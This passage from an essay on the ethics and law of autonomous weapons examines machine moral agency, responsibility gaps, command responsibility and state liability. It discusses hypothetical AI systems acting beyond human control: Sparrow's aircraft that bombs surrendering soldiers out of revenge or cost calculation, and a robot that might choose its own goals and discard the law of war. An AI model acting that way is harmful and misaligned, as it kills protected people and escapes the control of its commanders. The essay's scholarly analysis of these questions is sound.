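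Corporations and states have obligations, and people often blame them, although neither has a mind of its own. But a corporation has directors who can read the law, argue about it and change course, and shareholders who notice a fine. The people around a robot do the same things, but they already have obligations as its commander, operator or manufacturer. Giving the robot a further obligation would not add anyone who could understand it.

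The argument therefore shows that the robots of the Iraq war and the governor have no ethical obligations. It leaves open whether another machine could have them, because its second premise describes particular machines, and engineers may build different ones.

### Moral agents without minds

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a very different view in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argued that a machine can be a moral agent even if it has no mind. Veruggio's roadmap summarises the idea as "mind-less morality". In outline, the argument is:

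1. Something is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so.
2. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.
3. Some software meets both conditions.
4. Therefore some software is a moral agent.

Whether a program meets the conditions can depend on how closely someone examines it. A targeting program that improves with practice may seem to a soldier to change its own rules, while a programmer who can read the code sees one fixed procedure for learning. Floridi and Sanders accept this and say that anyone who calls something an agent must first specify the level of detail at which they are describing it.

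Floridi and Sanders separate the source of an action from the party that deserves praise or blame for it, and they do not conclude that software is responsible for what it does. A rescue dog that finds a child under rubble is the source of a good act, though few people would say the dog had done its moral duty. Floridi and Sanders propose that people modify, disconnect or delete software that causes evil.

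The separation is useful after an accident. When a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, investigators had to find out what the software had contributed before they could judge the crew, and they did not need a theory of machine consciousness to do so. But the separation also makes the term "moral agent" cover much more than usual. A worm that deletes hospital records might qualify, and the remedies are those engineers already use on faulty equipment. The conclusion is therefore compatible with the argument that robots lack obligations, since someone can accept that an autonomous gun was the source of a wrongful death and still deny that the gun had a duty to prevent it.

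### Where the ethical governor belongs

James Moor, an American philosopher, offered a way to describe machines without deciding all this first. In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) he distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

| Kind | What it is | Example from this debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | A machine whose use has good or bad effects on people | A TALON that inspects a bomb so that a soldier need not |
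| Implicit ethical agent | A machine whose design prevents certain bad outcomes, without any representation of ethics | A gun with steel stops that keep it from turning towards a school |
| Explicit ethical agent | A machine that represents ethical rules and reasons with them | The governor |
| Full ethical agent | A being that makes ethical judgements, can justify them, and has consciousness, intentions and free will | An ordinary adult |

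The governor is an explicit ethical agent because its memory contains prohibitions and its software draws conclusions from them. Alan Winfield's robot, which kept another robot out of a hole, is harder to classify. It compared numbers representing danger, and nothing in the program stated that letting someone fall was wrong. It might count as explicit because its designers specified whose danger mattered most, or as implicit because the program contained only a calculation.

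Moor thought researchers could work on explicit agents without first settling whether a machine could become a full one. This seems sensible, and it fits what Arkin did. The order of the table is not a ranking of safety, however. The steel stops will protect the school even if the map is out of date, while the governor will protect it only if somebody has recorded that it is a school.

The first three kinds of agent differ in how they come to conform to a rule. Only a full ethical agent is clearly a candidate for obligation or blame. Calling the governor an explicit ethical agent therefore accurately describes its software but does not change its moral status.

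### Acting for the right reasons

Suppose an autonomous weapon chose exactly the targets that a conscientious soldier would choose. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that something would still be missing:

1. It is morally better, in at least one respect, if whoever decides to kill in war does so for the right reasons.
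2. A machine cannot act for reasons, so it cannot act for the right ones.
3. Therefore a machine's decision to kill is morally deficient in at least one respect, even if a good soldier would have made the same decision.

They support the first premise by considering a soldier who has no concern for human life and is happy to have the chance to kill. He may follow every rule and attack only enemy fighters. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him, and Purves and colleagues think that a similar unease about machines is justified. (They also argue, like Elke Schwarz, that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, which would make the perfectly accurate weapon impossible in the first place.)

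One reply is that a soldier's motive does not decide whether an attack is lawful. If he reasonably identifies an enemy fighter and expects no excessive harm to civilians, the attack can comply with the law even if he enjoys it. His intention does matter, since a court would ask whether he meant to hit civilians, but he can intend to hit only soldiers and still act out of hatred. Even just-war theory, which requires a "right intention", applies that condition mainly to the decision to go to war. Lin and colleagues list it among the conditions for that decision, and give the example of a state that fights in self-defence but whose real motive is bloodlust.

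The reply is correct about the law, but Purves and colleagues are making a moral claim, and a lawful act can still be morally worse than it might have been. A better objection is to the comparison with the soldier, who is disturbing because he ought to care and does not. A machine that cannot care does not have this fault. If an attack must be made for reasons, they might come from the commander, who has good or bad reasons for sending the weapon. That answer is convincing when she knows what it will attack. If it selects a stranger hours after she switches it on, she has a reason for using the weapon but none for killing him in particular.

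The conclusion is only that machine killing is worse in one respect, and how much that matters depends on what else is at stake. If autonomous weapons killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, it would be hard to tell the civilians' families that the soldiers' better reasons were worth the extra deaths. If the two killed about the same number, the argument might reasonably settle the choice in favour of soldiers.

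### Human dignity

Opponents of autonomous weapons often say that it violates human dignity for a machine to decide that someone should die. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised this concern in 2013 when he called for national moratoria on such weapons. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Respect for human dignity requires that whoever decides to kill a person be able to recognise him as a person and grasp what his death means.
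2. A machine cannot do this.
3. Therefore letting a machine decide to kill a person violates his dignity.

This objection applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so better target recognition would not resolve it. It also concerns what people owe one another. The machine has no duty to respect anyone, so it is the commander who does wrong by handing over the decision.

Critics reply that people killed by ordinary weapons are not shown respect either. An artillery shell cannot identify the man it kills, and the gunner who fired it from 20 kilometres away may never have seen him. A landmine kills whoever steps on it. If these deaths do not violate dignity, it is unclear why a death from an autonomous gun should, especially if the gun selects targets more carefully.

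The comparison with the shell is weaker than it looks, because a person decided to fire the shell at a place where she had reason to think there were enemy soldiers. The mine is a closer match, since nobody decides to kill the particular man who steps on it. But more than 160 states have banned anti-personnel mines, which makes them an awkward example for a critic to use. The ban does not prove the dignity argument, because supporters of the ban were mainly concerned that mines kill civilians and go on killing after a war ends.

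A more serious objection seems to be that human soldiers often fail to provide the recognition that the argument demands. Fewer than half of the soldiers in the Army's 2006 survey agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. A soldier who despises the people at a checkpoint can at least see one of them as a person and hold fire, which the gun cannot do. Still, a family in a car would presumably prefer a machine that spared them to a soldier who could recognise their humanity and shot them anyway. Dignity can therefore be a reason against autonomous weapons without outweighing every other reason.

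### Which disagreements are real

Some of these disputes are largely about words. A good test is to stop using the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. To help with this, Veruggio proposed adding an asterisk to any word for a human quality when it describes a machine, so that people have intelligence and robots have intelligence*. He wants to prevent mistakes like concluding that something is a dog because dogs have four legs and it has four legs.

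Arkin's governor has obligations* in this sense, since each one is a line of code that makes the robot fire when certain conditions hold. The ethical adaptor, which shuts off weapons after unexpected harm, has guilt*. Nobody needs to deny either claim, but it is a mistake to drop the star later and suppose that the robot shares the blame with the officer who sent it. Lin and colleagues come close to this confusion. They use "artificial moral agents" for robots that can apply ethical rules, but when they discuss criminal law and say that only a moral agent can commit a crime, they plainly mean something much more demanding by the term.

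Applying the three meanings of obligation to each position shows where people actually differ:

| Position | Could its behaviour conform to the rules? | Do the rules bind the machine itself? | Could it deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veruggio and Operto | Not reliably, because learning robots are unpredictable | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes, perhaps better than soldiers | Not while people choose its goals | Not while people choose its goals |
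| Arkin | Eventually, better than soldiers | He codes rules for it but does not claim this | No, people accept responsibility |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes | Its acts can fall short of a moral standard | No |
| Purves and colleagues | They grant it for the sake of argument | No | No |
| Heyns | Doubtful, and not enough if it could | No | No |

Neither Floridi and Sanders nor those who deny that machines are moral agents think that people should blame a present-day military robot. They mostly disagree about whether "moral agent" means "source of harm" or "party that deserves blame". There is still a practical worry that using the first, broader meaning will make it easier for people to excuse themselves.

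The dispute about conformity is real, and tests could settle much of it. There is also a real dispute about whether people may let a machine that cannot have duties decide whom to kill. Veruggio and Heyns think this is wrong or at least extremely grave, while Arkin thinks it could be right if it saves enough civilians. They could agree on every fact about the software and still disagree about this, because they differ over how to weigh lives saved against the manner of a killing.

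Whether some future machine could have obligations of its own is also an open question, and armies may not want to find out. Lin and colleagues think that a robot could deserve blame only if it could choose its own goals, and that such a robot might choose to discard the law of war. They conclude that building one would be an unacceptable risk and would also shift responsibility from the commander to the robot. On their account, an army that wants an obedient weapon has to leave out the capacity that would allow the weapon to have obligations.

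## Who is answerable when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully

If no weapon that armies have or could soon build can deserve blame, people have to answer for unlawful killings by these weapons. The obvious candidates are the engineers who built the weapon and the officer who deployed it. Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently autonomous weapon would leave a responsibility gap, because neither the engineers, the officer, nor anyone else would be responsible.

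### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias made the argument about machines in general in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had suitable control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary product passes this control to the user by explaining in the instructions what the product will do. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

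Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot dog that adjusts its own walk and learns that galloping uses less battery power. It then gallops into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it, so it is unclear whether either had enough control to be responsible.

Programmers gradually lose control as their methods change. Someone who writes every instruction can inspect the program and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its designer can only test it and observe what it does. If it also keeps learning by trial and error while in use, her tests go out of date, and she has to allow some mistakes because it learns from them.

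This argument applies less well to weapons. An army can stop a weapon's software from learning before fielding it, so that earlier tests remain a guide to its behavior, although it can still behave unexpectedly in a new situation. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. Even a manufacturer that cannot control what a machine will do can decide whether to sell it. Matthias gives this little weight because he thinks society cannot do without such machines, citing planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. But an army can usually do without an autonomous weapon by having a soldier approve each attack or by using a different weapon.

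### The surrendering soldiers

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the best-known version of the argument about war. Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken them for a threat. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it may want revenge for other robots that the enemy destroyed. A soldier who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument can be set out in seven steps:

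1. An army may use a type of weapon only if somebody can, as a rule, fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates in this case are the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control the machine's choice.
4. The officer is not responsible, because her orders did not determine the machine's choice.
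5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. Therefore nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the attack.
7. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the enemy. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He says their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they were killed. He also points out that courts could not prosecute war crimes if nobody could identify the people responsible, and that wars would be worse as a result.

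He accepts that negligent programmers would be responsible. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. And if the weapon learns from experience, he thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

An army could lock up or destroy the machine, but Sparrow argues that this would punish it only if it could suffer. Its suffering would have to matter so much to people that, if it turned out to be innocent, they would feel they had seriously wronged it. An army would then have to worry as much about losing the machine as about losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

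Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not fully control them but not enough to be responsible for what they do. An army could declare the officer responsible for whatever the weapon did, but Sparrow thinks this would sometimes punish her for something she could not control. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer.

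Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He is concerned with machines that form and revise their own aims, and he says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons that can go astray. No army is known to have a machine that takes revenge. Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) describes a more realistic case, in which an officer orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for such targets. Some replies to Sparrow are much stronger when applied to the mistaken drone than to the vengeful aircraft.

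### Accepting the risk

According to Sparrow, the armed forces prefer to hold the officer who sends out the weapon responsible, because she accepts the risk that it will go wrong. If she orders artillery fire and a shell lands on a farmhouse, the army holds her responsible for the decision to fire, even though she did not aim at the farmhouse. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly argues that artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles had already moved soldiers further and further from the people they kill, and that AI speeds up this trend without changing the moral structure of responsibility.

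Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he finds it an odd way to treat "smart" weapons, since their supporters say they are more reliable than ordinary ones. If autonomy only meant unpredictability, officers would trust a weapon less the more autonomous it was. He concludes that autonomy must also mean that the weapon really chooses its targets, and that at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choices.

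This does not seem to excuse the officer. When she launches the weapon, she can know that it is more accurate than artillery on average and that it may still occasionally select a target nobody expected.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the comparison with child soldiers counts against Sparrow's position. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them. Simpson and Müller think Kony and his adult lieutenants are obviously responsible for the killings the children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous job to someone who lacks the competence to do it, even if they nearly have it, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver go out alone. They contrast this with the murder of a toddler, James Bulger, by two ten-year-olds in Britain in 1993. Unlike Kony, the boys' parents had not armed them or sent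 them out to fight, and if the parents could not have foreseen the murder, perhaps nobody was fully responsible for it.

Simpson and Müller are right about child soldiers, and their argument answers most versions of Sparrow's case. An officer is at least negligent if she launches an aircraft knowing that it may kill prisoners for reasons of its own, and it is not unfair to blame her.

Sparrow's best answer would be to change what the officer knew when she launched the aircraft. Suppose it had spared surrendering soldiers in ten thousand realistic tests, and nobody had reason to expect it to behave differently in battle. If a well-trained soldier with a perfect record suddenly murdered prisoners, most people would blame the soldier and not his commanding officer. The officer who launched the aircraft seems no more blameworthy than that commander, but there is no soldier to blame instead. This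 version of the case therefore does leave a gap in responsibility, although a much narrower one than Sparrow suggests.

### Sharing responsibility along the chain of command

Several people, rather than one, may be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility among people at different levels and limits what each of them may decide. If an autonomous weapon operates within that hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors are responsible for what it does.

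Dividing the blame works well when several people have each been a little careless. Suppose that an engineer tested the drone's ability to recognise surrender only in good weather, a general approved it without asking about rain, and an officer launched it in a storm over an army that was close to collapse. Each deserves part of the blame for the soldiers' deaths. The British inquiry into the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado found faults that were similarly spread out.

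But if the engineer, the general and the officer were all reasonably careful, none of them deserves blame, however responsibility is divided among them. Sparrow could therefore accept everything Schulzke says about hierarchies and still insist that some killings would be nobody's fault. *The Soldier's Share* (2023) avoids this conclusion by treating the weapon as a sophisticated tool, for which shared responsibility and the legal doctrine of command responsibility are enough. That is a fair description of the mistaken drone. But because tools cannot take revenge, it implies that the vengeful aircraft could not exist, and does little to settle who would be responsible if it did.

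Adam Mickiewicz University's *A Moral Bind?* summarises an article which argues that philosophers have neglected how military institutions work, including the incentives that commanders face. A general who approved a weapon has good reason to blame its failures on the officer who launched it, who in turn has good reason to blame the manufacturer. A seemingly fair scheme for sharing responsibility may still let most of the people involved avoid it unless someone outside the chain of command investigates.

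### How much control a commander has

Himmelreich attacks the idea that the officer lacks control. He defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine that can act but cannot be responsible does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would be. The first condition, that such a machine did something, separates these gaps from floods and landslides, which also kill people without anyone being responsible. He then defines control. An officer has control over an outcome if:

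1. there is an order she can give;
2. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
3. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

An officer who orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound at a particular time controls the bombing, even though a machine carries it out. If she orders the drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, she does not control whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers, because under slightly different conditions it would have bombed another column or none. But she does control a broader outcome, that the drone is on patrol and may bomb something. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome.

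Himmelreich compares the officer to a killer with two victims and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. An officer usually has better intentions than the killer, so Himmelreich adds the case of a rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander may deserve no blame, but she still has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise.

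Himmelreich describes the broader outcome as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", which is true whatever the officer does, but he adds in a footnote that it also includes the deployment of the drone. She therefore controls the decision to launch a weapon that carries certain risks. This is close to the military's view that she accepts the risk, but Himmelreich explains why accepting it is a form of control.

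Himmelreich also thinks the officer can foresee the danger, because everyone knows that weapons make mistakes, and the military will test the drone and tell her how often it fails. Matthias dismisses statistics as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error. Himmelreich's view is better for weapons. An officer who knows that a drone misreads surrender once in 50 encounters cannot predict which soldiers it will kill, but she knows enough to decide whether to send it.

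Himmelreich applies the same reasoning to a weapon with malicious intentions, but this is harder to accept. An officer can foresee that software will misread a scene, but knowing that anything might go wrong is hardly a warning that the weapon will take revenge. He leaves open how improbable an outcome can be before the officer stops being responsible for it. He also quotes Sparrow's suggestion in *Robots and Respect*, a later paper, that a machine without full moral agency might still have enough agency to disrupt the "transmission" of a human operator's intention. This is probably Sparrow's best answer, but it shows only that the officer did not intend the deaths. The rescue commander still has to explain the ranger's death, even though she did not intend it.

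Himmelreich explains well why the officer must answer for the attack, but he does not claim to show that she deserves blame. Whether she does depends on what evidence she had, what her role required and whether she was negligent or reckless.

### Tolerating a small gap

Simpson and Müller accept that some killings by robots may be nobody's fault and argue that this can be tolerable. They begin with the example of a bridge that officials require to withstand, say, five-ton vehicles and all but the rarest floods. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and if it collapses because someone drives a seven-ton lorry over it, the driver is. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building every bridge to survive such a flood would have been wasteful.

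On one view, regulators set the reliability required of a weapon, engineers have to achieve it, and officers have to use the weapon only in the conditions it was made for. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. But if the required reliability is less than perfect, a robot could meet it and still kill some civilians without anyone being to blame.

Simpson and Müller do not think this is acceptable merely because fewer people die in total. They use an example in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. A government can choose among three policies:

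| Policy | Expected deaths | Who is worse off than before |
|---|---|---|
| Cut everyone's risk to 1 in 1 million | 20 | Nobody |
| Cut the risk of 19 million people to 1 in 19 million, but raise that of the other million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 | 1 million people |
| Remove the risk for 10 million people and cut that of the other 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 10 | Nobody |

The second policy saves more lives than the first, but it puts a million people in greater danger to benefit the others. The third policy's benefits are unequal, but it does not endanger some people more to benefit others. Robots take soldiers on one side out of danger, so Simpson and Müller require that the robots also make civilians on the other side safer than if only human troops were fighting. An army that saved 500 of its own soldiers by causing the deaths of 50 more enemy civilians would fail this test. The risk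 to those civilians must also be as low as the technology allows.

Simpson and Müller's rule is about civilians, but it extends naturally to soldiers who have surrendered. Suppose that human troops kill one in every 100 soldiers who try to surrender, and the drone kills one in 1,000. If nobody could have made the drone more reliable, the rule would permit its use, and nobody would be to blame for those it killed. (The vengeful aircraft would not qualify for this excuse. Simpson and Müller think the people who send out a machine that nearly has a will of its own remain responsible for what it does.)

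Sparrow can accept part of this, since he recognises that accidents in war are sometimes nobody's fault and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to identify a responsible person. His remaining objection is about respect. A dead soldier's sister wants to know who decided to kill him, however rarely the weapon makes mistakes. Simpson and Müller reply that whether a way of killing shows disrespect depends partly on convention. People no longer regard artillery as disrespectful, and they may come to see robots in the same way. But people can get used to things that are wrong, as soldiers did with anti-personnel mines, which most states later banned. Simpson and Müller's argument about risk is much stronger than their argument about respect, but it depends on how robots compare with soldiers, which nobody has yet measured well.

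### What criminal law requires

Himmelreich notes that the US Army tells its officers they are "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". This responsibility is part of an officer's job, and she can lose a promotion or a post because of it, but it does not make her guilty of every crime her soldiers commit.

A prosecutor could treat the attack on the surrendering soldiers as the officer's own act. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof explains that war crimes require wilful action, meaning that the accused acted with intent or recklessly, by knowingly taking an unjustified risk. An officer who launched the drone after reading that it often ignored white flags might well be guilty, but one who had not thought about white flags probably would not be.

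The other possibility is command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty because of crimes her subordinates committed. A prosecutor has to show that she had effective control over them, knew about the crimes or culpably failed to find out, and did not take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers a military commander who "should have known" what her forces were doing.

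If the law did not require knowledge or neglect, an officer who had trained her soldiers well, watched them carefully and arrested a murderer among them within the hour could still go to prison for the murder. That would punish her for her rank and give her less reason to take those precautions.

The doctrine of command responsibility fits machines badly because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone that cannot have a guilty mind cannot commit one. The commander also cannot punish the drone, though she can withdraw it. A court might extend the doctrine by analogy, but it would still have to ask what she knew. If the drone kills surrendering soldiers on Monday, and she learns of it and launches the drone again unchanged on Tuesday, the case against her is strong for Tuesday's deaths, but there may be none for Monday's.

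*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, builds on such difficulties to argue that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees accountability. According to Harvard Law School's summary, programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability, and without accountability there would be no deterrence of future crimes and no retribution for victims. The legal problem is real, but deterrence does not depend entirely on criminal trials, because officers may also fear dismissal and manufacturers may fear losing their contracts.

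More recent legal commentary has largely refined this analysis. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causing an attack from being legally responsible for it. A programmer may have contributed to the deaths, but a court also needs evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is harder to find when the weapon's behaviour results from learning, misread sensor data or a malfunction. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility by dividing up the decision. It links this to victims' right to a remedy, which includes reparations and a hearing before an independent body.

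### Making the state pay

Sparrow's list of candidates leaves out the state. A state is not a person, but it chose to buy the weapon, and it can explain its decisions, apologise, change its procedures and pay compensation. International law already holds states responsible for what their armed forces do.

Crootof (2022), in a later article also called *War Torts*, explains that states must make reparations for acts that break international law, but nobody is liable for lawful, unintended harm, however many civilians suffer it. If the vengeful aircraft bombed soldiers whose surrender was obvious, the state would struggle to deny a breach. But after an attack by the mistaken drone, the state might argue that it had tested the drone thoroughly, taken all feasible precautions and made an honest mistake. If that argument succeeded, the families would have no right to anything.

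In a 2016 article, Crootof proposed "war torts" to deal with this. A tort is a wrong for which a court can order compensation, often when no crime has been committed. Her examples of what an autonomous weapon might do without anyone intending it include sinking a cruise ship and shooting down a passenger jet. She accepts that nobody should face criminal punishment in such cases. Instead, the state that used the weapon would pay for the harm, and the victims would not have to prove fault. Crootof points out that modern tort law grew out of the Industrial Revolution, when new machines injured people whom nobody had meant to hurt. War torts would exist alongside criminal law, so a reckless officer could still face trial.

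The proposal would help victims who lack evidence. After an attack by a Kargu-2 or a similar drone, outsiders may be unable to tell whether an operator chose the target, and the army may refuse to release its records. If the state had to pay either way, victims would need to prove only that its weapon caused the harm. The state would also have a financial reason to improve its weapons.

But a rich state might simply treat the payments as a cost of fighting. States would also first have to agree to create the system and accept a court or commission to run it. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that, at present, "you don't really have liability in war." A military can sue the supplier of a bad product, but the people it wrongly attacks have little access to the courts. By contrast, some manufacturers of self-driving cars intend to accept full responsibility for accidents.

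Sparrow's best reply would be that making the state responsible does not satisfy his first condition, which is that we can identify the *persons* responsible for an attack. Himmelreich quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer's similar view that there can be "no justice in war if there are not, ultimately, responsible men and women". A payment from taxpayers does not show that anyone in particular took the killing seriously. But if every official and officer acted reasonably, insisting on a guilty individual would only lead to an innocent person being blamed. An explanation and compensation from the state seem to be the most the families could fairly demand.

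### The moral crumple zone

The risk of blaming the wrong person is at least as serious as the risk of blaming nobody. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In two of her examples, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, public attention focused on the operators or pilots even though the design of the automated systems had contributed a good deal.

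Suppose the drone marks the surrendering soldiers as attackers and a lieutenant must decide whether to approve the attack. She has eight seconds, a blurred picture and a screen full of other warnings. She has been trained to trust the software, and she approves. On paper there is no responsibility gap, because a person selected the target and her name is in the log. But she had little chance to prevent the killing, and the people who designed the screen and set the time limit had much more. The Patriot inquiry that recommended a reprimand for the tactical director over the F/A-18 shows how easily an investigation can focus on the last person involved.

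Sparrow noticed part of this problem in 2007. He described fighter pilots whose computers turn radar data into icons showing which aircraft are hostile and how dangerous they are, and asked whether a pilot is still responsible if an icon is wrong. Requiring a human to approve every attack therefore does not fully settle who is responsible. It could make things worse if armies use the approval mainly to establish whom to blame.

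Operators should still sometimes be blamed. If the lieutenant had a clear picture and could see raised hands, she should have refused. An investigator needs to find out what she could see, how long she had, whether refusing was realistic and what had happened to others who refused.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often call for "meaningful" human control over weapons, partly to rule out approvals like the lieutenant's. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely by setting two conditions.

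The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons. For example, it should stop attacking soldiers who surrender. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that she is morally responsible for its effects.

The mistaken drone fails the tracking condition because the soldiers' surrender made no difference to what it did. Adding the lieutenant does not help if she cannot see the surrender either. A drone that reliably held fire when soldiers surrendered could satisfy the condition without anyone approving each attack. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which has a rule against attacking people who have surrendered, is an attempt to build part of such a system.

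Tracing depends more on institutions. An officer who has studied the drone's test results and knows that smoke can hide a white flag might satisfy the tracing condition. A contractor's engineer would not if he knows everything about the software but believes the army alone is responsible for its effects. Nor would an officer who accepts responsibility but does not know how the drone works. An army could have many people like these two and nobody who meets the whole condition.

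Himmelreich presents his own account of control as an alternative. By his definition, an officer has control when the outcome depends on her order, even if the machine does not respond to moral reasons at all. She can therefore have complete control over a massacre. Tracking and tracing are better for deciding whether an army should use a weapon, while Himmelreich's definition is better for deciding who must answer after it has gone wrong. An officer who knowingly uses a weapon that fails the tracking condition cannot excuse herself by saying that it was out of meaningful control, because she chose to use it anyway.

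Neither condition has an obvious threshold. A drone that recognises 999 surrenders out of 1,000 responds to the right reasons nearly all the time, but the theory does not specify whether that is enough. Simpson and Müller's comparison with human troops is one way to decide.

### Blame, punishment and payment

Much of the disagreement about the responsibility gap comes from treating blame, punishment and compensation as one thing. Someone deserves blame if she acted badly and had no adequate excuse. Punishment by a court requires more, including a law that she broke and proof of the state of mind it specifies. Compensation requires no wrongdoing. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. The company may be right to sell the drug and still owe those patients compensation. The table applies these distinctions to different versions of the attack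 on the surrendering soldiers.

| What happened | Who deserves blame | Whom a court could punish | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer knew that the drone often ignored surrenders and launched it anyway | The officer, and any superior who knew and ordered it | The same people, for recklessness | The state |
| The manufacturer hid bad test results | The people who hid them | Those people, though perhaps for fraud and not a war crime | The state, which could then sue the manufacturer |
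| Several people were each a little careless | Each of them, to some extent | Perhaps nobody, though the military could discipline them | The state |
| A lieutenant approved the attack in eight seconds on false information | Mainly those who gave her eight seconds and a bad screen | Probably nobody, unless someone acted recklessly | The state |
| Everyone took reasonable care and the drone made a rare mistake | Nobody | Nobody | The state, if it accepted a system like Crootof's |

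Someone is to blame unless everyone took reasonable care. Cases where no one can be punished are more common, because ordinary carelessness may deserve blame without being a war crime. The philosopher John Danaher, whose work Himmelreich cites, calls the result a "retribution gap", in which people want to see a wrongdoer punished and cannot find one. This may put pressure on a military to make the lieutenant a scapegoat.

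The state should pay in every case, even when someone is guilty, because a convicted officer probably could not compensate a hundred families. It also owes the families an explanation of what the drone detected, who decided to use it and what the tests had shown. An officer can have a duty to help explain even if she did nothing wrong, and armies could prepare by keeping records that an outside investigator can read.

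## Law and government policy on human responsibility

Governments have written their rules for people and so have mostly avoided the question of whether a machine could have duties. Under the law of war and US military policy, the person who uses a weapon must obey the rules, however much the weapon does by itself. How much control that person must have over an attack remains unsettled.

### Whom the rules bind

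*Autonomous Weapons*, a law journal article on how existing law can regulate such weapons, gives the usual legal view that the law of war "imposes obligations on humans, and these obligations cannot be delegated to machines".

US policy likewise places duties on people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons. The Department of Defense also has five principles for AI, the first of which requires its personnel to use judgement and care "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". Responsibility for development covers early design decisions like those that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns.

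On this view, the autonomous gun at the checkpoint cannot break the law of war, since the law does not bind it. The legal question is whether a person using the robot can judge proportionality, though critics of autonomous weapons often ask whether the robot itself could. A captain may lawfully fire a torpedo, which cannot weigh civilian harm either, if she has weighed it herself. So a robot's inability to make legal judgements does not by itself make it unlawful to use, and an officer cannot defend herself by arguing that the judgement was the robot's job.

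### What a commander must do when she cannot foresee each target

The US military's main guide to these duties is its 2015 Law of War Manual. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised the part on deciding whether a target is lawful. According to the Department's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, personnel must presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions to verify targets, and the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) notes that this duty now has its own subsection. But they may act quickly, on a good-faith assessment of the information they have at the time.

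These rules are fairly easy to apply under remote control, because the soldier at the screen can assess each car as it approaches. A soldier who switches on an autonomous gun in the morning will not be there to assess a bus that arrives at noon. If the duties are hers, she has to meet them when she switches the gun on, for everything it might attack before someone switches it off.

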